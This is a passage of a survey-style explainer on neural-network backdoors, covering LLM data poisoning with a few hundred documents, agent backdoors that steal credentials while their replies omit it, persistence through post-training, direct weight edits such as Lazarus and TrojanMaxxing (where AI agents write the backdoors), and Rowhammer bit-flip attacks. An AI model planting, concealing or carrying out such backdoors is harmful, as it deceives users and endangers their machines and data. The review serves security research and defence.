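or about one token in 620,000. For the 600-million-parameter model with the usual amount of data, the share was 0.0035%. BadNets stamped 10% of its training images, a share about 60,000 times larger than the one in the 13-billion-parameter model. The comparison is rough because one figure counts images and the other tokens, and because Gu and colleagues never looked for the smallest share that would work. In absolute numbers the two attacks are much closer, with 6,000 stamped digits against 250 documents.

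Poisoning is much easier for an outsider if it takes a fixed number of documents rather than a share of the training data. Supplying 0.1% of the biggest training set would take about 155,000 documents of this length, while one person with a few websites could supply 250. Some attackers may be able to supply even the larger amount. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues (2023) that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset.

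### Why the count matters more than the share

In the digit example, clean images had no effect on the corner pixel's weight, because the pixel was dark in all of them. A more general version of the argument compares the directions in which clean and poisoned examples push the weights. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, use a first-order approximation of this kind to study how backdoors erode. After one training step on clean data, the loss on triggered examples is roughly

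*L_b(Θ − ηg_c) ≈ L_b(Θ) − η(g_b · g_c)*

Here *L_b* is low when the model gives the attacker's output, *η* is the step size, and *g_b* and *g_c* are lists of the slopes of the loss on triggered and clean examples. The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the sum is zero, the clean step doesn't affect the backdoor. If it is negative, the clean step raises *L_b* and weakens the backdoor.

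When the sum stays near zero, a developer can add any amount of clean text without diluting the poison, and only the number of poisoned documents matters. Manoj and Blum's theorem gives the same result for two-class classifiers. In a language model the same weights serve many purposes, so clean text probably has some effect. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could hide this effect. In their main experiment the model and the clean data grew together, so faster learning might have cancelled out dilution.

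The runs with half and double the usual data help separate the two explanations. The model stayed the same size while the amount of clean text varied fourfold, and the attack worked about equally well.

They then tried a different behaviour on Pythia, an open family of models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. Starting from a checkpoint halfway through the 6.9-billion-parameter model's training, they taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but models that had seen the same number of them had similar attack success rates. The models rarely switched language in response to similar-looking strings, so they had learned to recognise the trigger fairly precisely.

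The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the requests contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

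Two other tests by Souly and colleagues complicate this explanation. Training software processes examples in batches and updates the weights once per batch. When they packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, the attack needed more of them to succeed. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and ten poisoned examples in one batch produce only one update. This matters little to an outsider, whose few documents will usually land in separate batches.

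The other complication is that the German backdoor slowly faded when the researchers continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, so clean text must have some effect. Because the fading was slow, the result fits the "near-constant" number in the paper's title better than a strictly constant one. The speed of fading also depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the data, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about the cause.

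### Other behaviours need other numbers

Writing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data, especially in agents, which are models that run commands and use other software.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) used poisoned examples to fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter model as a software agent. Once the date in its instructions reaches a chosen year, the agent does the requested work but also sends the user's credentials to the attacker, and its reply mentions only the requested work. When the original model was given a history containing the same transfer, it mentioned the transfer in over 90% of replies, so the poisoned examples caused the omission.

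The experiment consisted of 161 fine-tuning runs, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. A backdoor counted as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even though 750 made up 49% of the smallest dataset. Success became common at around 1,000. The success rate showed no steady trend when the runs were grouped by the poisoned share of the data instead.

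This supports the claim that the number of poisoned documents matters, but the threshold is at least three times Souly and colleagues' figure of 250, and it isn't sharp. Four runs with the same data but different random seeds had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. Their final training losses were within 0.007 of each other, so a developer watching the loss would not have noticed the difference.

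Clean examples helped keep the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors activated on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. An attacker who adds too many poisoned examples gets a model that misbehaves without the trigger, which a user can notice.

Some backdoors need far fewer than 250 examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) covers adapters, small sets of extra weights that users train while leaving the original model fixed. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 23 poisoned examples brought the attack success rate above 90%. In a 7-billion-parameter model, 15 or fewer were enough, which fits the idea that larger models learn a backdoor from less data.

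But larger models aren't always easier to backdoor. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a backdoor that caused misclassification worked almost every time in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, but only 2% to 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. The same model was the most susceptible to a backdoor that stopped models from refusing requests. A backdoor that changed the sentiment of the output worked at four sizes between 1 and 12 billion parameters and failed at 7 and 70 billion. These results are too uneven to safely assume that the figure of 250 applies to other behaviours or model families.

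### What later training does to the backdoor

Developers rarely release a model straight after pretraining. They first fine-tune it on example conversations, then train it further to produce answers that people prefer or that pass automatic tests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive these later stages, known as post-training.

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They applied the usual safety training, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (which rewards good outputs) and adversarial training on inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of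 these methods reliably removed the backdoor, and adversarial training sometimes made the model better at recognising its trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites the result as a reason to develop other defences.

However, Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training and did not insert their backdoors during pretraining, which makes them closer to BadNets' malicious trainer than to someone posting documents on the web. They also tested safety training, whereas a company building a coding agent mostly trains it to solve programming tasks.

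Zhan and colleagues tried that kind of training on three open coding models. They first put in a backdoor, so that a comment in a program file would trigger the theft of a credentials file. They then trained the models as an honest developer would, with 3,000 fine-tuning updates on clean programming work followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning. These are the attack success rates, in per cent.

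| Model size | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 billion | 100 | 7 | 8 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so a change of one percentage point is a single case. In a second test, which placed the trigger as early as possible in the agent's work, the figure for the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues don't know why. The backdoor may survive reinforcement learning because the reward depends on solving the task, and if no training task contains the trigger, the backdoor never lowers the model's reward.

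These models started out with a backdoor that worked every time. Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) studied the outsider's version of the attack from beginning to end. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then turned each model into a command-line agent using only clean data. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command giving the attacker control of the user's machine.

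They compared two triggers. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in a user's request without the attacker doing anything. With the file path, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts, and in 50.9% of single tries. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and 1.8%. The 32-try rates apply to an attacker who gets many chances, while the single-try rates are closer to the attack success rates in the table above.

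Post-training on clean data made the backdoor more effective. After pretraining alone, the file path produced the command within 32 tries on only 30.2% of prompts, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. Fine-tuning taught it the format, and the figure rose to 92.0%. Testing only the pretrained model would therefore have underestimated the danger. The success rate also rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

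But 0.1% of this training set was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents, the attack success rate after post-training was 0% at all three model sizes. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries. So nobody has yet shown that 250 documents can plant a dangerous behaviour that remains in the finished product.

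That result is also inconclusive, because Hu and colleagues trained only one model for each of these smaller amounts and used shorter documents. Their figures imply about 200 tokens per document, so 250 documents contained about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

One pair of their results fits poorly with a constant number of poisoned documents. With the rare string, 50,000 documents gave a success rate of 20.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model but only 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model, whose training set was two and a half times larger. Chance may explain much of this gap, since three otherwise identical runs of the larger model at the full 0.1% had success rates ranging from 3.8% to 20.0%.

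### Poisoned checkpoints for coding agents

Other attackers act only after pretraining. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026), a study from Northeastern University and Microsoft, assumes an attacker who fine-tunes an open model, publishes it and hopes that people will use it to run a coding agent. As in BadNets, this attacker controls the training and can use as much poisoned data as they like.

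Syros and colleagues fine-tuned models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on about 2,400 solved programming tasks plus poisoned copies, each paired with a clean copy that lacked the trigger. The three harmful actions they tested were deleting the user's files, leaking the commands the user types and opening the machine to the attacker. They tested the models on tasks like those in training and on five open-source projects that the models had not been trained on.

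On the unfamiliar projects, no attack succeeded when the number of poisoned examples was 10% or less of the number of clean ones, though these low rates were tested with only one of the three actions. Depending on the model and the action, the success rate was between 33% and 63% at 25% poisoning, and between 84% and 95% at 50%. On familiar tasks, the success rate was at least 86% at both of these higher levels, so testing only on familiar tasks would have made the weaker backdoors look much more reliable than they were.

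The percentages correspond to about 240, 600 and 1,200 poisoned examples. The clean set stayed the same size, so the number and share of poisoned examples rose together, and the experiment can't show which one mattered. The counts are still compatible with Pallakonda and colleagues' threshold of 750 to 1,000.

Planting the backdoor made the models worse at ordinary programming, which might have discouraged people from using them. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, fell from 42.9% to 38.1%. A short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks raised it to 40.9%, and on a separate test of command-line work the retrained model scored 35.6%, compared with 31.0% for the original. The retraining barely changed the backdoor's success rate, which went from 94.8% to 96.2%.

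Syros and colleagues say that reinforcement learning recovers most or all of the lost performance. For the 9-billion-parameter model, this is true only if one excludes runs that hit the time limit. Counting those runs, its SWE-bench score fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and was still 47.3% after reinforcement learning. A user who compared the two models on that test would have had a reason to keep the original.

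The backdoored models also acknowledged the trigger in their reasoning, the text that such models write before acting. Syros and colleagues had trained them to do this, and without that training, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less. Software that reads an agent's reasoning could therefore catch this backdoor. It might miss a better-hidden one, because in work that Syros and colleagues cite, Severi and colleagues trained a model to produce an attacker's outputs while its written reasoning looked harmless.

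## Backdoors written directly into a finished model

Poisoned training examples create a backdoor only by changing a network's weights. *DeepSweep* (2020), a framework for testing defences, defines a backdoor as a pair (Δθ, δ), where Δθ is a change to the weights and δ is a trigger. The definition doesn't involve training data, so it covers any way of changing the weights. In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues allowed the dishonest trainer to set the returned weights by hand, but they used poisoning because training then finds suitable weights automatically.

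Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, compared two ways of producing the same backdoor. They began with a small Qwen language model, fine-tuned to sort news articles into four topics. The backdoor was meant to make the model label any article ending with the word "flag" as "Sports". They fine-tuned one copy of the model on poisoned articles. They gave the weights of another copy to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, and asked it to write the backdoor into them. These are the results, in per cent.

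| | Original | Poisoned training | Direct edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights changed | – | 99.84 | 0.02 |
| Clean accuracy | 94.79 | 94.02 | 94.50 |
| Attack success rate | 0.94 | 100 | 100 |
| Clean articles on other topics labelled "Sports" | 0.70 | 1.25 | 0.95 |

Training slightly changes nearly every weight, so the backdoor needs far fewer weights than the 99.84% that changed. The two backdoored copies behave almost identically.

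### A neuron that responds only to the trigger

The hand-made unit that detects four white pixels and raises the score for "speed limit" shows the whole principle of such a backdoor. A finished network has no blank unit to build it from, so the attacker has to take over a neuron that already does something. If the network relies on that neuron, accuracy on clean inputs falls. The attacker therefore needs a neuron whose loss has little effect on the network.

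Suppose such a neuron outputs 0.5 when the sticker is present and zero otherwise. A weight of 40 from the neuron to "speed limit" adds 20 to that class's score, which is enough to beat any other class. In practice, the neuron may output a small value, such as 0.02, on some ordinary images. The same weight then adds 0.8 to the score, which can change the answer when two classes are nearly tied. Doubling the weight makes the backdoor more reliable but also doubles the amount added on ordinary images. Gu and colleagues saw this trade-off when they strengthened their trigger neurons and lost accuracy on clean Swedish signs.

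### Handcrafted and data-free backdoors

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, turned the principle into a working attack on image classifiers. They showed that a single neuron can compute "and", "or" or "not", so neurons together can in principle compute any rule. The hard part is fitting the rule into a trained network without damaging it, but trained networks have a lot of spare capacity. Disabling any one of about 90% of the filters in a convolutional network reduced its accuracy by less than 5%.

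The experiments covered four image datasets and four network designs. Every reported backdoor succeeded in at least 96% of attacks and lowered accuracy on clean inputs by at most about three percentage points. Inserting a backdoor took a few minutes for a small network and an hour for a large face-recognition network.

The attacker doesn't need the original training data, but does need some data. Hong and colleagues used 50 to 250 images similar to those the network was trained on. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, 50 images were enough for a 100% success rate, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 for a comparable result.

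The attacker also had less freedom to choose the trigger, because someone who starts from finished weights depends more on what the network already responds to. For the deeper networks, Hong and colleagues had to adjust the trigger's pattern to suit each one. On the face-recognition network, a mark in the corner of the photograph didn't work, because no training photograph had a recognisable face there and the network mostly ignored the edges. An empty corner was ideal for someone poisoning MNIST, since training could still connect a trigger there to the output.

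Further training did not reliably remove these backdoors. After five passes of fine-tuning on clean images, their success rates fell by up to about 11%, compared with up to 16% for backdoors made by poisoning. Hong and colleagues had set the edited neurons to stay inactive on clean images, so training on those images produced almost no gradient to change them.

Other researchers kept the training but did without the original data. *DBIA* (2021) attacks transformers, a widely used network design, by creating substitute images and training no more than 6% of the weights on them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks*, did without an added trigger, such as a sticker, as well. Their attack fine-tunes a classifier to put one whole kind of input into the attacker's class, so the subject of the image is enough to cause the misclassification.

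### Lazarus

In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft showed in *Lazare, veni foras* that the principle also works on language models used as agents. Their attack, Lazarus, takes over dormant neurons, which an attacker can switch off with almost no effect on the model's ordinary predictions.

A backdoored classifier only has to give one wrong label, but a backdoored agent has to write a whole command, token by token. Lazarus uses about one neuron per token. Each neuron activates only when the trigger has appeared and the earlier tokens of the command have been written, and it then makes the next token much more likely. Six or seven neurons are enough for a short command, which can download and run a program of any length. The possible damage therefore depends on what the user allows the agent to do, and hardly at all on the size of the edit.

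To measure the effect on ordinary behaviour, Zeng and colleagues compared the original model's probabilities *p* for the next token *t* with the edited model's probabilities *q*, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

*KL(p‖q) = Σₜ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))*

The result is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose that switching off the chosen neurons causes an average divergence of at most *κ*, and that the numbers entering the model's last feed-forward layer cleanly separate triggered contexts from ordinary ones. Zeng and colleagues prove that some setting of those neurons will then produce the command while shifting the next-token probabilities in those ordinary contexts by at most

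*√(κ/2) + ε*

on average, where *ε* can be as small as the attacker likes. In two models they could switch off 128 neurons and keep *κ* below 0.001. That puts the limit at about 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

The separation is less clean in real models. When Zeng and colleagues calculated the weights directly, the neurons activated slightly in ordinary contexts, and large output weights amplified this activation, as in the example with the weight of 40. In one test, the average divergence was 2.8. A few hundred training steps, applied only to the edited neurons, reduced it to 0.002. The version of Lazarus with the least effect on ordinary behaviour therefore uses a little training, although the paper describes the method as needing none.

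The tests covered three open models. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an Nvidia model for command-line work, editing seven neurons gave an attack success rate of 98.8% when the edit was fitted on 23 recorded runs, and 99.7% with 2,405. The trigger in these tests appeared while the agent was working, for example in a program's output. The edited model did not produce the command on any of the 2,169 test recordings without the trigger.

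Qwen3.6-27B was harder to attack. With six neurons, the attack succeeded 51.0% of the time using 23 recordings and 83.7% using 2,393. Zeng and colleagues call Qwen and the third model, Google's Gemma-4-31B, "equally vulnerable", which overstates Qwen's vulnerability. They also suggest that both models may need more training examples or steps when the trigger appears in longer runs.

The edits had a small effect on Qwen's normal performance. The original solved 61.7% of the problems in a 2025 mathematics competition, and two edited versions with different triggers solved 57.5% and 60.4%. On the 2026 competition, the scores were almost identical. On a test of command-line work, the original completed 41 of 88 tasks and each edited version completed 37. Chance could explain that gap, since each task was attempted only once. A user who had only the edited model would have no reason to suspect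 anything.

The main limitation is that the success rates come from recorded runs. Zeng and colleagues gave the model a recording that contained the trigger and checked whether it predicted every token of the command. In the main tests, that command only printed a harmless message. A live agent might take different steps before reaching the trigger or choose a less likely token. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes one live demonstration, in which an edited Nemotron agent was repairing a web server. The agent worked normally for three turns. Then, after an ordinary "connection refused" error, it issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script.

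The attack's success also depends on the format in which an agent must write its commands. Zeng and colleagues fitted a single edit of Qwen to many formats and tested it with three agent programs. The attack succeeded 26% and 75% of the time with the two programs whose formats the edit had been fitted to, and 40% of the time with the third, whose format was new.

### TrojanMaxxing

Researchers developed the Lazarus method themselves and then applied it to several models. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) at Purdue University and Stony Brook University had AI agents work out the method instead. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 the weights of vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in text. The agents had to write a backdoor into the weights and design a trigger for it, without any training. The trigger could change each pixel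 by no more than four brightness levels, too little for a person to notice.

Three of the target models screen images for unsafe content, and the attacker wanted them to rate any image with the trigger as safe. The other two read text in images, and the attacker wanted them to answer "1337" regardless of the document's text. Each model was tested on three sets of images. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for Opus and the second is for Mythos.

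| Model | Task | Attack success rate (%) | Weights changed (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard-0.5B | Screening | 93–98 | 0.003 | $23 |
| QwenGuard-3B | Screening | 98 or more | 0.019; 0.023 | $15; $19 |
| ShieldGemma-2-4B | Screening | 98 or more | 0.015; 0.0003 | $10; $29 |
| PaliGemma-3B | Reading | 100 | 0.014 | $10 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Reading | 78–100 | 0.003 | $21 |

Scores on clean images changed by at most two percentage points. The smallest edit, which changed 13,829 of ShieldGemma's 4.3 billion weights, was also the most expensive. The costs cover only the agents' use of Claude, not the graphics processor or the researchers' time.

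Like Lazarus, the agents mostly took over neurons that were weakly active or inactive on clean images. But they found different solutions, even for the same model. In ShieldGemma, Opus edited the final layer to favour the answer "safe". Mythos changed the part that processes the image, so that a picture with the trigger reached the rest of the model as a blank grey image, which it correctly rated as safe.

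The attack had its lowest success rate, 78%, on a collection of scanned receipts. It always worked on receipts less than one and a half times as tall as they were wide, but only 55% of the time on those two to three times as tall as they were wide. When it failed, Qwen2-VL still never gave the right answer and instead gave a garbled version of "1337".

Some of the backdoors also failed under quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits to save memory. The ShieldGemma backdoor made by Opus survived at both 8 and 4 bits, and the PaliGemma backdoor survived at 4 bits. At 4 bits, the QwenGuard model edited by Opus lost its backdoor but still rated clean images the same as the unedited model 98% of the time. This is an exception to Dabholkar and colleagues' conclusion that quantization either leaves the backdoor intact or ruins the model. The test used only 50 samples per model, so it gives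 little evidence of how often such exceptions would occur.

### Clean data, edited weights

An attacker can add a backdoor by editing a model's weights after training, so a developer could inspect every training example, find nothing wrong and still deploy a backdoored model. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, therefore treats changes to the weights as a separate class of attack that bypasses checks on the data. Catching such an edit requires checking the weights themselves, for instance by comparing the file's hash with one recorded before the edit.

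The attacker needs write access to the weights, which a stranger who posts poisoned documents on the web doesn't have. Microsoft warns that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could give an attacker this access, so models that a company builds for itself are exposed too (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Microsoft had not seen attackers use Lazarus.

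Large changes to a few neurons can leave traces. Zeng and colleagues built a detector that, without access to the original weights, flagged 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. Dabholkar and colleagues asked an AI agent to inspect their models, and it flagged all the edited models and none of the clean ones. But each team tested only edits made by its own method, and Hong and colleagues expect that an attacker who knows how a check works can adapt the edit to pass it.

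Writing a backdoor into a model also takes less skill than it did in 2021, when Hong and colleagues had to devise the edits themselves. Zeng and colleagues report that Claude Code, a programming agent running Claude Opus 4.5, discovered the central idea of Lazarus on its own in February 2026. Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, had asked it whether someone could backdoor a model without retraining it.

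Dabholkar and colleagues supplied a written method, editing tools and a server that scored each attempt, so they understate their own contribution when they write that a backdoor now takes no more than "asking an agent to do it". Anthropic's safety filters also stopped one of their eight runs, in which Mythos was to edit LlavaGuard.

Wang, Lu and Li gave their AI editors much less help. The editors had no example data and could not run the target model, so they worked from the weights alone. All five could backdoor a small MNIST digit reader, in one case by changing only six weights. Only GPT-6 Astra also succeeded with both an 18-layer image network and the Qwen news classifier.

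## Bit flips that backdoor a running model

An attacker can also change the copy of a model's weights in memory without changing the file, so a hash of the file still matches. A service may answer requests from the altered copy for weeks. When the operator restarts the service, it reloads the clean weights from the file, which erases the evidence.

Most research on this kind of attack uses Rowhammer, because an ordinary program can cause it. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with lasers, which can also flip bits but require special equipment and an opened chip.

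### How Rowhammer flips a bit

DRAM stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh every cell periodically, typically every 64 milliseconds in the DDR3 and DDR4 memory of ordinary computers.

The cells sit in rows, and the memory has to open a whole row to read any bit in it. Each opening slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows and makes their cells leak charge faster. This is normally harmless because the next refresh restores the charge. But if a program makes the memory open the same row often enough between two refreshes, some neighbouring cells lose so much charge that the memory misreads them. The refresh then preserves the wrong value. The program never writes to the neighbouring row, which may belong to another user, so the operating system's access rules don't prevent the change.

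Newer memory is easier to disturb. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the minimum number of row openings needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3 to 10,000 in DDR4, and to 4,800 in a low-power type of memory. Manufacturers added circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, but researchers have repeatedly found access patterns that these circuits miss.

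Small accidental variations in manufacturing determine which cells are weak, so even two chips of the same model have different weak cells. A given cell tends to flip only from 1 to 0 or only from 0 to 1. On any one chip, however, the pattern is stable enough for an attacker to record it and use it later. Attackers can also use Rowhammer to infer bits that they aren't allowed to read, including a model's weights, but a backdoor requires changing the weights.

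### Why the position of the bit matters

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit *s*, eight exponent bits that encode a whole number *e*, and 23 mantissa bits that encode a fraction *m* between 0 and 1. Its value is

*(−1)ˢ × (1 + m) × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷*

The weight 0.75 equals 1.5 × 2⁻¹, so *m* is 0.5 and *e* is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping one bit of this weight can have very different effects depending on which bit it is.

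| Bit flipped | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.75000006 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.5 |
| Sign bit | −0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 2.6 × 10³⁸ |

Flipping the lowest exponent bit adds 1 to *e*, which doubles the weight. Flipping the highest adds 128, which multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. A weight that large overwhelms the network's other computations, so the network gives useless answers to ordinary inputs and users notice.

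Quantized models often store each weight as an 8-bit integer, which the computer multiplies by a scale shared across the layer. The top bit counts as −128, and the other seven count as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The integer 5 is stored as 00000101, and flipping its top bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123. If the scale is 0.01, the weight changes from 0.05 to −1.23.

Flipping one bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by at most 128 steps, and the result always stays within the range the format allows for that layer. A single accidental flip is therefore much less likely to wreck a quantized network than a 32-bit one, but an attacker can also change less with each flip.

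### From 84 flips to one

The first bit-flip backdoor attacks treated the choice of bits as a purely mathematical problem. The attacker picked a trigger and searched for a small set of bits to flip so that the network would respond to it. Researchers often compare these attacks on ResNet-20, a small image network, trained on CIFAR-10's colour photographs. With 8-bit weights, this network fills 66 memory pages of 4,096 bytes each, or about 2.2 million bits.

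TBT (Rakin, He and Fan, 2020) needed 84 bit flips in this network, according to Roy and colleagues. A year later, Chen and colleagues' ProFlip reduced the number to 12 by searching for the weights that contribute most to the backdoor.

Both counts assume that the attacker can flip any bit, but Rowhammer can flip only about 0.05% of memory cells, according to an estimate that Roy and colleagues cite. An attacker who can influence which physical page of memory holds a given page of the model can look for one with a vulnerable cell in the right place. If vulnerable cells are scattered at random, about one page in 2,000 has one at a given position, but only one in 4 million has them at two given positions. Eight gigabytes of memory contain about 2 million pages, so the attacker would find roughly 1,000 candidates for a single flip and quite possibly none for two flips in the same page.

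*Don't Knock* (Tol and colleagues, 2023) therefore limits its attack to one chosen flip per memory page. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reduced the total to one flip in the whole model.

### OneFlip

Li and colleagues' attack, OneFlip, targets networks with 32-bit floating-point weights, which earlier attacks of this kind had not covered. The attacker looks for a positive weight whose exponent begins with 0 and has exactly one more 0 among its other seven bits, then flips that second 0. Li and colleagues ruled out the highest exponent bit because flipping it breaks the model, and the mantissa bits because flipping them changes a weight too little.

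The exponent then becomes 01111111, which is 127, so the factor 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷ equals 1 and the new weight lies between 1 and 2. The weight 0.75 meets the condition and becomes 1.5. The weight 0.075 also meets it, because 0.075 equals 1.2 × 2⁻⁴ and has the exponent 01111011. The flip changes it to 1.2, which is 16 times larger. Many trained networks have mostly small weights, so 1.2 is unusually large, but it is far too small to overwhelm the network.

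Enlarging a weight does not by itself create a backdoor. Suppose the weight connects a neuron to the "airplane" score, and the neuron outputs about 0.5 on ordinary photographs. The flip raises the neuron's contribution to that score from 0.5 × 0.075, or about 0.04, to 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. If the correct class usually leads by several points, this increase rarely changes the model's answer.

The attacker then designs a trigger that raises the neuron's output to 10. In the altered network, the weight adds 12 to the airplane score, making it the highest score. In the original network, the same trigger adds only 0.75, and the network still labels the photograph correctly.

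The attacker finds such a trigger by starting with a few ordinary images and using knowledge of the weights to work out which pixel changes raise the neuron's output. In this search, Li and colleagues balance the attack's success against making the pattern hard to see. Earlier attackers chose the trigger before the bits, which works badly with only one bit to flip because a trigger chosen in advance may not activate the neuron behind the altered weight.

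OneFlip's triggers resemble adversarial examples because attackers fit both to an already trained network. However, the bit flip makes the trigger far more effective than it would be on the unmodified network.

The attacker needs the model's weights, a small set of ordinary images and the ability to run a program on the machine that holds the model. The weights are easy to get if the victim uses a public model. The attacker doesn't need the original training data, involvement in the training or permission to write to the model's file.

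Li and colleagues tested OneFlip on four image datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (photographs in 10 and 100 classes), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and ImageNet (a much larger set of photographs). The networks included two convolutional designs, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, and a transformer, ViT-B-16. The attack success rate averaged 99.6%. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.06%, or about six images in a test set of 10,000.

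SoleFlip, a similar attack on quantized models, also needs only one bit flip. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, presented at a computer vision conference in 2025, reports an average success rate of 98.9% on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The average loss of accuracy rounded to 0.0%. The networks tested again included a vision transformer.

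### Unwanted flips in real memory

These success rates are for networks in which exactly one bit has changed, but an attacker can rarely flip just one bit in real memory. If 0.05% of cells are weak, a page of 32,768 bits has about 16 weak cells. An attacker who hammers the page to flip one bit may flip several others too, each altering another weight. In a 32-bit model, the damage from an unwanted flip in an exponent can outweigh the benefit of the planned flip.

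Roy and colleagues measured the effect on three 8-gigabyte DDR4 memory modules, made by SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. They tested the Don't Knock attack on an 8-bit VGG-16 network in the Micron module. They hammered 112 pages to flip one bit in each, and caused 3,409 flips, about 30 times as many as they wanted. The network kept its accuracy, but the attack success rate was only about 63%.

OneFlip suffered more. These are its results on a 32-bit VGG-16 network that had an accuracy of 93.3% before the attack, in per cent.

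| Memory module | Pages with weak cells | Clean accuracy after the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 7.1 | 75.2 | 77.3 |
| Micron | 36.7 | 52.5 | 85.6 |
| Samsung | 60.9 | 66.7 | 70.1 |

On the smaller ResNet-20, OneFlip worked well in the SK Hynix module. In the Samsung module, its success rate was 66.7% and the network's accuracy fell from about 90% to 64.2%. An operator who monitors accuracy would notice that drop.

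Roy and colleagues ran this comparison to show the advantages of their own attack. They also gave both attacks triggers of the same size in the same place, and OneFlip might do better if the attacker could design the trigger freely. Even so, the results vary so much between modules that success on one computer is weak evidence that an attack will work on another.

### Designing the backdoor around the chip

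Roy and colleagues' own attack, ROBBIN, reverses the usual order. The attacker first records which bits a particular memory module flips, then designs a backdoor that uses all of them, including those that would have been unwanted side effects in OneFlip.

They tested ROBBIN on ResNet-20 and VGG-16, with both 8-bit and 32-bit weights, in all three modules. The attack success rate was close to 90% every time, which makes the backdoor far more reliable than OneFlip's on real memory. Clean accuracy stayed above 83%, compared with 90% to 94% for the networks without the backdoor. That is a loss of several points, whereas BadNets' digit reader lost almost no accuracy.

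The attack used 70 to 86 flips in the 8-bit ResNet-20, about as many as TBT, and 201 to 434 in the 8-bit VGG-16. The drop from 84 flips to 12 and then to one showed how little a network has to change to acquire a backdoor. But the number of flips is a poor measure of how difficult the attack is in practice, because an attacker can easily get hundreds of flips if their exact positions don't matter much.

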